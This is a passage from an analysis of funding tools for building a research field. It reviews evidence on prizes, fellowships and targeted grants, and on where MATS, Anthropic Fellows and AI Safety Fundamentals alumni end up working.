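The device does well on the first two requirements. It is weakest on the last, because training methods could change during a multi-year contract. "An aligned model" does badly on all of them, for the same reasons that "solve alignment" is a poor winning condition for a prize. Other security hardware, such as equipment that prevents the theft of a model, looks more suitable because testers can attack it and record whether they succeed.

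For products that are still far from ready, Kremer and colleagues recommend asking users to pay part of the price, because a product can meet a technical specification and still be of little use. That check would be hard to apply to a device its users don't want. They also warn that companies will lobby for specifications that favour their own designs. A contract for devices that limit traffic to one megabyte a second would exclude a manufacturer with a better way of detecting training. Specifying only that the device must prevent training would let that manufacturer compete, but the tests would cost more and leave more room for dispute.

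## Recognition prizes and the growth of scientific topics

A recognition prize needs no specification or test, because a jury chooses among work that researchers have already done. It doesn't pay anyone to enter a field, so it can help build one only indirectly, by persuading other people that a subject is important or has a future.

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest study of whether topics grow faster after a prize. It covers 405 prizes, including the Wolf Prize and the Turing Award, awarded about 2,900 times in total between 1970 and 2007. It links these prizes to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines and compares each topic's growth after its first prize with the growth of similar topics that had won none. The result was not obvious in advance, as the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had argued that a prize might advertise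 a promising subject but might also suggest that the best work on it was over.

### Matching the topics

The topics came from Wikipedia's scientific articles, and software had assigned papers to each topic by analysing their text. Jin and colleagues linked a prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gives about four topics per award, so some "prizewinning" topics were probably not ones the jury meant to recognise.

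For each of these topics, the researchers looked for five others in the same discipline that had grown in almost the same way over the ten years before the prize. They compared topics on six measures, including papers, citations, new entrants and "star" scientists (the most cited 5% in the discipline). They chose the matches so that the averages for the prizewinning topics and their matches did not differ significantly on any measure in any of those years.

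Their measure of the gap that opened afterwards is

Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(matched topics).

A Δ of zero means no difference, and any other value can be converted to a percentage difference with e^Δ − 1. Ten years after the prize, Δ for continuing scientists was 0.4366, so prizewinning topics had 54.8% more continuing scientists (e^0.4366 ≈ 1.548).

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Δ | Gap |
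|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.3351 | 40% |
| Citations | 0.2825 | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 0.2232 | 25% |
| Continuing scientists | 0.4366 | 55% |
| New entrants | 0.3129 | 37% |
| Star scientists | 0.3878 | 47% |

These gaps are for the tenth year; after five years they were between 17% and 30%. From the decade before the prize to the decade after, the yearly number of entrants rose about 2.6-fold in the prizewinning topics, but it also roughly doubled in the matched topics.

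Growth also varied a lot around the averages. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own five matches, when chance alone would give about 50%, so a funder with a single prize to give has only slightly favourable odds that the winning topic will outgrow similar ones.

The figures on people are the most relevant to durability. Nearly half of the new entrants were at the start of their careers, and the prize-giver was not paying them, so this comes close to meeting the first criterion. But the study has no data on whether they found permanent posts or trained anyone.

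### Grants, cash and recent work

Extra NIH grants do not appear to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 prizewinning topics that received NIH money between 1985 and 2005. These topics outgrew the matched topics even though they had about the same NIH funding or slightly less before the prize, and their number of grants stayed flat afterwards.

In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Uzzi said the team had found no evidence that "money drives science" and added, "Rather, it is a prize that has that effect." The data support a weaker conclusion. They suggest that NIH grants did not cause the difference between two groups of topics, most of which had NIH grants. They leave out money from universities, companies and other funders, and the extra researchers must have had funding from somewhere.

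Topics grew faster when the prize rewarded recent work, belonged to a single discipline or came with money. Recency, which Jin and colleagues measured by how long the winner had been working on the topic, mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in recency was associated with a Δ about 14% larger for new entrants and 15% larger for citations. For citations, Δ was about 5% larger when the prize was discipline-specific and about 2% larger when it included cash. Money seems to have mattered little here, as it did compared with medals in English farming.

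Uzzi's explanation is that a prize for recent work makes scientists expect a boom, while a prize for older work makes them think they have missed it. Another possibility is that juries know things the publication record doesn't yet show, especially about recent topics.

### Whether juries foresee growth

Jin and colleagues call the relationship they found "non-causal" and say that a firm conclusion may require new data or a natural experiment. Later readers have been less cautious. Rethink Priorities describes "huge positive effects" and gives the study a lot of weight because of its "unusually high internal validity". *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) says earlier work found that prizes "boost the growth of scientific topics".

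The distinction matters because jurors are experts who may know of a breakthrough before it affects the number of papers. Matching on past growth does not rule this out.

The timing of the growth doesn't show whether the prize caused it or the jury foresaw it. The gap opens in the year after the prize, but the matching holds it near zero until then, so growth that the jury foresaw would also first appear just after the prize. Research often takes more than a year to plan, carry out and publish, so some of the earliest growth probably came from projects already under way.

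There is direct evidence that this kind of matching can miss differences that existed before the prize. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), by Tian, Huang and colleagues including Jin, Ma and Uzzi, compared the winners of 2,460 prizes with scientists whose yearly papers and citations were indistinguishable from theirs up to the prize. From four or five years before the prize, the winners' papers became more innovative than those of their matches, for example by combining earlier research in more unusual ways, and the gap widened until the prize year. The study compared scientists, not topics, but a jury that notices such a change in a scientist's work might also notice a promising topic. Tian and colleagues avoid causal claims because prizes are partly predictable.

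Weak evidence also suggests that experts are not especially good at forecasting growth. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) examined the topics that eight research funders named in the most grants. Between 21% and 36% of them became fast growers, meaning that their yearly number of papers at least tripled within three years and reached 100. The rate for topics drawn at random from a pool of promising candidates would have been 22%. However, Gracia's company has its own unpublished method for detecting such topics, and his way of matching names may have put the funders at a disadvantage. Funders also have good reasons to support topics that are not about to triple in size.

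Even a little foresight by the jury would change the result considerably. Suppose that, without a prize, the winning topics would still have had 20% more entrants than their matches by the tenth year. The prize would then account for only a 14% increase (1.37 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.14) instead of 37%. Nobody knows how much larger the winning topics would have been without a prize. The published gaps could also understate the effect of prizes, because including topics that the jury never had in mind would dilute a real effect. Foresight seems the more serious problem, so the gaps are more likely to be overstatements.

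### Citations to work that already existed

One way round the problem is to look only at papers the winner wrote before the prize. The prize can't have improved those papers, so a sudden rise in their citations suggests that readers have changed their minds about them. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) did this for biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation. An appointment is a major honour, but it is also partly a fellowship, because it brings a large research budget for at least five years.

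They paired 3,636 papers by future investigators with papers by scientists who had won early-career awards. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year and had almost the same citation record up to the appointment. The overall gain in citations was small and went mainly to very recent papers. Papers from the year before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the control papers, which averaged 68. Most older papers gained little or nothing.

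The gain was larger for younger or less eminent winners, probably because scientists already near the top have less status left to gain. It was also larger for papers on novel subjects, which Azoulay and colleagues attribute to readers relying most on a scientist's status when the work itself is hard to judge. That is encouraging for a young field, where outsiders often can't tell which papers are good.

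### The winner's neighbours

In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied how the same appointments affected other people's papers on the same subjects. They found these papers with software that the US National Library of Medicine uses to suggest similar articles, then compared each one with an unrelated paper from the same journal issue.

After the appointment, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison, and they never recovered. Papers by the winner's earlier collaborators showed no such decline. Few of the lost citations seem to have gone to the winners, whose own gain was modest. Reschke and colleagues suspect that other researchers came to see the subject as belonging to the winner and avoided it. In support of this, they found that the loss of citations from closely related new papers was more than 2.5 times the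 loss from other papers.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues counted new papers and people across whole topics, while the second study followed old papers in very narrow areas, each with about 126 related articles. Scientists could enter a broad topic in large numbers and still avoid the winner's narrow area within it. Selection might also bias the second study, but in the opposite direction, if the Institute appointed people whose subjects had just peaked. Reschke and colleagues found a similar loss when they compared fields of the same size and maturity, which makes this bias less likely.

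The new entrants may have come from other topics in the same discipline. If two topics would each have attracted 100 entrants, and a prize moves ten people from one to the other, the prizewinning topic ends up with 22% more entrants than the other (110 against 90), although the discipline has gained nobody. Jin and colleagues found no unusual change in the matched topics after the prize, which is evidence against a large transfer from those topics, but the entrants could have left others. *The missing Nobels*, a review of the prize landscape, points out that a shift of attention need not be a loss to science if people move to more valuable work, so a funder may not mind one.

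In the least-cited 20–30% of areas, however, a prize increased citations to the neighbouring papers. Reschke and colleagues think that recognition makes an obscure subject look legitimate, and that an established subject no longer needs this. The increase in these little-cited areas, together with the larger gains for novel work and less eminent winners, suggests that prizes help young topics more than old ones. But all of this evidence comes from American biomedicine, where even an obscure subject belongs to a well-funded discipline.

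### Who wins prizes, and which fields lack them

Prizes go to a fairly small and closely connected group. *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science* (Ma and Uzzi, 2018) covers more than 3,000 prizes and 10,455 winners. About 64% of the winners had won at least two different prizes, and 14% had won five or more. Prizes became more concentrated after 1985, even though their number was growing quickly. Ma and Uzzi could trace the advisers, students and co-authors of 2,034 winners, and 74% of these belonged to a single network.

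This may partly reflect merit, since excellent scientists often train other excellent scientists. But it means that a new prize could easily go to people who already have several, and draw little attention to anything new. Prizes are also unevenly spread across subjects. According to *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, five of 114 fields accounted for more than half of the science Nobels from 1995 to 2017, and most fields won none.

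*The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) compares the number of prestigious awards across fields, relative to each field's size. It screened about 2,700 prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious by combining expert ratings, Wikipedia page views, news coverage, prize money and age. It then divided the number of awards in each field by the number of academics at leading American universities. Physics and astronomy received about five awards a year per thousand academics, while computer science received 1.4. Psychology had no prize of its own on the list.

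None of the 99 prizes is specific to AI, let alone AI safety. But the list leaves out smaller specialist awards, so AI safety may have a regular award that isn't yet well known enough to qualify.

A new prize can become prestigious fairly quickly. Half of the 99 prizes date from after 1980, and a third from after 2000. The Abel Prize in mathematics, first awarded in 2003, already ranks seventh. It pays about $750,000, while the Fields Medal, which ranks fifth, pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars. Among prizes of the same age, those that paid twice as much had only about 6% more page views, and even that difference may exist because prestigious prizes attract donors.

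### A prize for a topic with few senior scientists

AI safety and cooperative AI are younger than most of the topics in these studies. Jin and colleagues could include a topic only if a prizewinner had already published ten papers on it, and they needed a ten-year record to match it with other topics. Their results therefore provide little evidence about new topics.

A prize might still give such a subject the prestige it lacks, which Frickel and Gross count among the resources that help a movement succeed. A respected award could persuade a university department that work on AI safety deserves a post. The 47% gap in star scientists suggests that a prize might also attract established scientists, who could supervise students whom the field currently has too few senior people to train.

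The shortage of senior people also makes a prize harder to run. An annual award for lifetime achievement would soon run out of suitable winners, and the jurors would often be the winners' colleagues. Adding respected computer scientists from outside the field would make the jury more independent and would probably make the award more convincing to hiring departments.

An award for younger researchers would avoid the shortage of candidates. Only three of the 99 leading prizes have this aim, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that early-career prizes may do more good for the money, because they reward people who still need funds for research. Recognising talent early is difficult, though it seems to be easiest in mathematics. In a subject where specialists disagree about what needs solving, a jury could reward a fashionable method that later disappoints, and the prize might draw newcomers into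 unproductive work.

The funder could also attach conditions to the prize. Winners of the Balzan Prizes must spend half of the money on projects by young researchers. Only four of the 91 leading prizes that pay money have any such rule. For a small field this looks sensible, because the senior winner brings prestige and the younger researchers get paid work. It is also a partial return to push funding, because the part of the prize that most directly adds people to the field is in effect a set of small fellowships.

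A new award could also help answer the causal question. The jury could record its shortlist before choosing a winner, and researchers could later compare the winner's topic with the topics of candidates who narrowly lost. Gracia's sealing method, which stores a dated digital fingerprint of a list, would let the jury keep the names secret for ten years and then prove that nobody had changed them.

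## Fellowships and the cost of moving researchers

The Balzan rule adds people to a field by paying them to work in it, and a fellowship does this directly. A fellowship may train someone, bring in someone who would otherwise have worked on a different subject, or certify someone to employers who can't easily judge the work. Programmes often claim all three benefits, but each needs different evidence.

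If a fellowship trains people, fellows should do better work than similar applicants the programme rejected, and the difference should last after the stipend ends. Extra papers written during the fellowship are weaker evidence of training, because the stipend also gives fellows more time for research.

To see whether a fellowship moves researchers into a field, a researcher would compare what fellows and rejected applicants worked on before the competition with what they work on five years later. Counting the fellows who now work in the field is not enough, because some would have entered it anyway.

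If a fellowship helps by certifying the fellow, job offers or grants would arrive before the fellow has had time to learn much. Certification doesn't necessarily enlarge a field. If two equally good candidates in the same subject apply for one post, a fellowship may determine which of them gets it without adding anyone to the field. It adds someone only if the employer would otherwise have hired from another subject or hired nobody.

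### Applicants just above and below the line

Fellowship committees usually score applicants and fund them from the top down. Applicants just above the cut-off differ little from those just below it, since one slightly harsher reviewer could have reversed their places. Comparing these two groups, which economists call a regression discontinuity, removes most of the selection effect.

Agencies make exceptions, so some people below the line get money and some above it do not. Researchers allow for this by calculating

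effect = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the share of applicants funded at the cut-off.

In an invented example, applicants just above the line later publish an average of 5.8 papers, and those just below it publish 5.2. The agency funded 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The effect of a fellowship is the difference in papers divided by the difference in the share funded, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper.

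That is also roughly what happened in American biomedicine. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. These fellowships support people who have a doctorate but usually no permanent post. Winning one led to about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave a similar result, which suggests that selection did not badly distort it.

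One extra paper is a modest gain. Many rejected applicants probably found another postdoctoral job in a well-funded laboratory. If so, the study compares a fellowship with the next best position, not with leaving science. A fellowship could matter more in a young field with few other positions. The estimate also applies only to applicants near the cut-off, so it may be wrong for outstanding applicants or for those a larger programme would have to accept.

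The same fellowships seem to have done more for people's careers. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the fellowships raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The chance of an R01, the agency's standard grant for an independent project, rose by 4.6 to 6.1 points, or about five additional R01 recipients per 100 fellows. Training may explain these gains, but so may the credential, because reviewers of later applications can see the fellowship on the applicant's CV.

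Results from other programmes are less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of Russian grants in medicine, found that papers, citations and doctorates increased no more among winners than among rejected applicants. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect, but the paper attributes even this to young scientists who already published a lot and were becoming more productive anyway.

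*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reviews the few studies of how postdoctoral work affects careers. Longer postdoctoral appointments were not associated with better academic posts, and one study found that biomedical scientists who did a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who did not.

### Long support for established scientists

A bigger and more flexible award might achieve more. Ordinary NIH grants have short review cycles, require applicants to specify results in advance and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives its investigators longer support, tolerates early failure and lets them change their plans.

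Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the two systems. They tracked the work of 73 life scientists whom the Institute supported in 1993, 1994 and 1995, continuing through 2006. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, the comparison groups were 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 with MERIT awards, which NIH gave to highly promising projects. There was no cut-off score to use, so they gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records resembled those of Howard Hughes investigators, and then used difference-in-differences.

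The investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison scientists. The economists also looked at how often scientists began using new keywords to describe their work, and concluded that the programme had led the investigators to explore new lines of research.

The effect may be too large to be true, according to Nintil, a blog that examines research on science funding. Nintil also reports that Azoulay is unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale, since the Institute supports a narrow elite. Selection is another concern, because Tian and colleagues found that prizewinners were becoming more innovative years before their prizes, and the Institute's judges may have noticed similar changes in the researchers they chose. The Institute's support also differs from an NIH grant in length, freedom and prestige, so the comparison can't show which of these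 mattered.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academic researchers how hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length would affect their plans. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The grants were hypothetical, but the result makes sense, because a tenured professor whose risky project fails still has a salary. A three-year fellow with no job to go to has good reason to choose a safe project, however much freedom the funder offers.

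### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Howard Hughes investigators chose their own new directions, whereas a field-builder usually has a particular one in mind. NIH sometimes sets money aside for proposals on a subject it wants more scientists to study. Thomas Insel, when he directed NIH's mental health institute, said one purpose of this funding was to open up neglected fields.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using the same National Library of Medicine software that Reschke and colleagues used to find a prizewinner's neighbours. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on that similarity, the money available and the likely number of competitors.

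Whether scientists applied depended far more on how similar their work was to the call than on money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the call had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

In the study's online appendix, Myers also reports that staying one standard deviation closer to earlier work was worth as much to scientists as a fourfold increase in expected grant money, so a funder who wants them to move that far would have to quadruple the money they can expect. One standard deviation is a short distance. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA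 vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys.

"Expected" money is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a grant pays $300,000 a year and an applicant has a one-in-five chance of getting it. Applying is then worth $60,000 a year on average. To quadruple that, the funder could offer $1.2 million a year at the same odds, or keep the grant at $300,000 and fund four applicants in five. With a fixed number of applicants, both options cost the same, but the second funds four times as many projects. The second option works only if most of the applicants are worth funding.

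The first option adds $900,000 a year to each grant, close to the extra $1 million a year in the abstract of a 2018 draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract has "a substantial amount of funding" instead of a dollar figure.

These estimates could be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists may have left those gaps because the subjects were unattractive. But Congress also influences the choice of subjects and may favour promising ones, which would bias the estimates downward. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive, so funders may get something for the extra cost.

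It is more doubtful that they stayed. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) says in its summary of the draft that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. If that is right, a typical four-year grant kept researchers on the subject for about four years, and few stayed permanently.

Moving can also make a researcher's work less influential. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that the impact of a new paper or patent falls as its authors move further from their earlier work. They call this the pivot penalty. For papers, they measured the distance by comparing the journals cited in the new work with those its authors had cited before.

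An anonymous review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but cautions that the rewards of a move may take longer to arrive, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that journals are an imperfect proxy for fields. Citations might also be a poor measure for a funder who wants work on a neglected subject, since few people are there to cite it. But an academic who expects fewer citations still has a reason not to move, whether or not the work is good.

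### Recruiting early

Both studies support recruiting people early in their careers, although neither compares recruiting students with redirecting professors. Myers lists what makes it hard to change direction, including specialised knowledge, preferences about what to work on, and pieces of laboratory equipment that often cost over $100,000 each. A new doctoral student has hardly any of these to give up. The student also has little earlier work to move away from, so the pivot penalty should be small.

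Early recruitment also looks cheap. If a fellow costs, say, $80,000 a year, the extra $1 million in Myers's draft would support a dozen for a year. They would produce less than an experienced scientist at first, but they might work on the subject for 30 years or more.

The main drawback is delay, because training a scientist takes 5 to 15 years after a first degree, according to Myers's (2016) review of the evidence, *The Direction of Biomedical Science*. If a funder increases research spending faster than people can qualify, some of the money may raise the pay of existing researchers instead. One study in the review found that each 10% increase in US government research spending in the early 1980s was associated with a 4–5% rise in wages for scientists in the targeted areas, though a later study of academic pay found no such pattern. Fellowships address the shortage more directly than grants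 do, but fellowships for undergraduates cannot produce results within three years.

Beginners also need supervisors. Since similarity has such a strong effect, a funder could find the few established researchers whose work is already very close to the new subject and pay them to take students. This would avoid the large payments needed to bring in senior researchers whose work is less similar.

### Rockefeller money and the new physics

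In the 1920s, Rockefeller philanthropies paid for a fellowship programme run by the National Research Council, an organisation of American scientists. The programme recruited early and found its fellows a growing market for their skills. Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* that the Rockefeller Foundation was anxious not to seem to dictate the course of research, so it let the Council's committees choose fellows by their achievement or promise.

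Quantum mechanics, the new theory of atoms and particles, came from Europe in the mid-1920s, and American universities needed people who could teach it. Robert Oppenheimer earned a doctorate at Göttingen in 1927, held a Council fellowship at Harvard and Caltech, and then taught the subject at Berkeley and Caltech from 1929. Warren Weaver, the physicist who would run the Foundation's programme in molecular biology, still regarded quantum mechanics as a passing fashion. According to Kohler, quantum mechanics was firmly established in American universities by 1932.

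The fellowships were only part of the cause. European physicists visited or emigrated to the United States, and other Americans studied abroad with other funding. More importantly, American universities were expanding. Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* records that the share of young Americans in higher education rose from 4.9% in 1910 to 15.2% in 1940, while annual doctorates rose from 615 in 1920 to 3,290 in 1940. More students meant more teaching posts, and industrial laboratories were hiring too.

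Rockefeller money also helped to build the departments that could employ the fellows, so a funder who copied only the fellowships would leave out the larger part of the spending. The General Education Board, another of the family's philanthropies, put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States. It gave 98% of this to nine institutions and earmarked only 1.1% for research. Most Rockefeller science funding in this period paid for buildings and endowments. Even from 1929 to 1932, when the Foundation was turning towards research, it spent $7.98 million on capital investment in the natural sciences and $1.86 million on the Council's fellowships.

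### When the jobs run out

American biomedicine shows what happens when training grows faster than the number of permanent posts. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, with increases of almost 15% a year. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe describes how universities responded by training more scientists and building more laboratories. Then the growth stopped, and inflation reduced the budget's real value every year. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2000 would have finished in 2005, when more people were competing for less money. Jaffe, who supports higher science funding, thinks the surge hurt American life scientists.

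*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compares postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine with those in other sciences before and after the doubling. The average time they had spent in their latest postdoctoral job rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two in other sciences, so the difference-in-differences is roughly six months. Some laboratories may have used the new money to keep good people longer, but the increase is also consistent with people waiting for permanent jobs that did not exist.

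Myers reports that the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen suggested that agencies provide bridging money to carry scientists through such falls in funding. That would help if the fall were temporary, but if an agency has trained more people than anyone will ever employ, the money would mainly postpone their departure.

NIH's Pathway to Independence Award helps researchers move from a postdoctoral job to a faculty post. It pays for up to two years of supervised research and then up to three years of independent research, but the independent phase begins only once a university or similar institution has hired the researcher into a suitable post. The hiring department gets a recruit who brings research money, and NIH stops paying for people no institution will hire. An ordinary fellowship has no such hiring condition.

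Because the award picks strong candidates and continues only for those who find jobs, its alumni would be impressive even if it had no effect. Only a comparison like Jacob and Lefgren's would show whether the award made a difference.

A bridging award also depends on a university having a post to fill. It can persuade a department to choose one candidate over another, and perhaps to hire a year earlier, but three years of research money is a weak reason for a university to commit to paying a professor for decades in a subject it doesn't teach. Fellowships of either kind fill a field only if there are jobs afterwards. If a funder trains 50 people a year for a subject in which employers hire ten a year, most of them will have to find other work unless the funder also pays for posts or finds someone else who will.

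## Where AI safety fellows go

Most AI safety fellowships last less than six months, which is too short to train a scientist from the beginning. The programmes therefore look for people who already have most of the skills for research, and offer them a mentor, a project and contact with employers. Most alumni still work on AI safety, by the programmes' own published figures, but nobody knows how many would be doing so without a fellowship.

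### How MATS chooses and supports its fellows

MATS, one of the largest programmes, has supported more than 500 researchers since it began in the winter of 2021–22. Its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. In autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks of research, mainly in Berkeley and London, with $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 100 researchers mentor each group, many of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows.

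The summer 2026 figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's unsigned 2026 analysis of how it selects fellows.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and then scored the remaining applications. For experimental research, the largest track, the formula was

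score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

High scorers could apply to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed them and then ranked the people they wanted. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list. Competition has increased quickly. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

### The scale of the programmes

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026, and that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some people complete more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers is smaller. Among the other independent programmes, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows, and Pivotal has 129 alumni from seven groups.

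AI companies now run their own programmes. The first Anthropic Fellows programme was a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic has since taken more than 200 fellows.

| Programme | Length | Support | Fellows so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, computing, housing, meals and travel | More than 500 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing | More than 200 |
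| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend and computing support | Pilot began in September 2026 |

Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), more than three times what MATS pays, although MATS also covers housing and meals. OpenAI gives its fellows mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

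More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety. This is one of the more reliable outcome figures, because Anthropic knows whom it has hired. It is weaker evidence that the programme trains people well. Anthropic can see how well fellows do research during four months of supervised work before offering them jobs, so the figure could be just as high if the programme selected good people and taught them very little.

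### What MATS alumni told the programme

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%. Only one person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

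People who have left a field may be less inclined to answer its surveys. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, of whom 56 reported working on alignment and 85 did not reply. The true share is

(56 + number of non-respondents working on alignment) ÷ 157.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | Share of all alumni in alignment |
|---|---|
| None work on alignment | 36% |
| They are half as likely to as those who replied | 57% |
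| They are just as likely to | 78% |
| All work on alignment | 90% |

Neither extreme is believable, but we can't narrow the range from the survey alone. The share also depends on whether independent researchers are counted. They may be living on short grants or savings, and one respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Counting only people with jobs or internships lowers the minimum possible share from 36% to 22%. This narrower definition seems better for judging whether a field can last, because it includes only people whom someone has chosen to employ.

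In a 2026 announcement, MATS gave a higher figure, saying that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. It did not explain how it classified people or how many it could trace. After the 2024 survey, MATS had said that it was looking up every alumnus separately. If the new figure comes from that work, non-response should be a smaller problem than before.

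The 2026 selection analysis also reports another alumni survey, which MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, but the analysis gives no response rate. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The written summary ranks connections and CVs above skills, which contradicts the table. The numbers are close enough that training and certification both seem to matter to alumni.

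The table of employers lists 94% of the latest group at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. Most people must appear in both columns, so the table cannot show how many work on safety.

### Nine fellowships and a course

A wider data set gives a similar result, though its definitions are weaker. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of past participants across nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and 84 from ERA. About 80% seemed to be working on AI safety.

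Clay calls the 80% figure preliminary. He used AI tools and his own quick judgement to decide who was working on AI safety, and told a reader he had no formal definition. The data set covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to mention it. It also includes some people who were still fellows at the time. All of this probably makes the figure too high, and Żurek expects lower figures for short or remote programmes in particular.

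The count of repeat fellowships is more reliable because it requires less judgement. Clay found that 72 people, or 11%, later did another fellowship. The share was 20% at ERA and 7% at MATS. One reader pointed out that a second fellowship can be a sensible step for someone changing career, since six months of support may suit some people better than three. But a second fellowship is still temporary, and someone who moves from one to the next counts as having stayed in the field even if nobody has offered them a lasting job. The 11% will also rise as recent fellows have time to start a second fellowship.

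AI Safety Fundamentals, a much cheaper programme, has the best before-and-after figures. It is an introductory course of readings and group discussions, and it offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 each. The organisers judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Early in 2024 they searched for everyone online, surveyed them and found 123 working on it roughly full-time. The organisers give this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

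The organisers credited the course with only some of the 105 additional people. Eighty-five had already said on their application that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and the organisers believe most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost about £150,000, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

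Even the 20 may include people who would have entered the field without the course, because AI attracted far more public attention after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 108 applicants who received no offer lived through the same two years, so the organisers could have estimated how much of the rise from 5% to 36% was due to the course by looking them up as well.

### Do fellowships supply AI companies with capabilities researchers?

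Some critics think that these programmes do harm by training people who then help AI companies build more powerful systems. Three of the alumni covered by MATS's 2024 survey reported working on capabilities, but two of them replied too late for the main results. Including them would raise the share working on capabilities from 1.4% to 4.1%. The three jobs, as MATS lists them, show how hard it is to separate capabilities work from safety work. At least one was on the Anthropic team that does pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, while another involved start-ups meant to improve safety.

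Defenders of the programmes reply that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so an extra safety researcher makes a larger difference than an extra capabilities researcher. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven.

This ratio is the right thing to look at if two assumptions hold: dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work, and all researchers in a group contribute equally. In that case,

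safety work done in time = safety researchers × (capabilities work required ÷ capabilities researchers).

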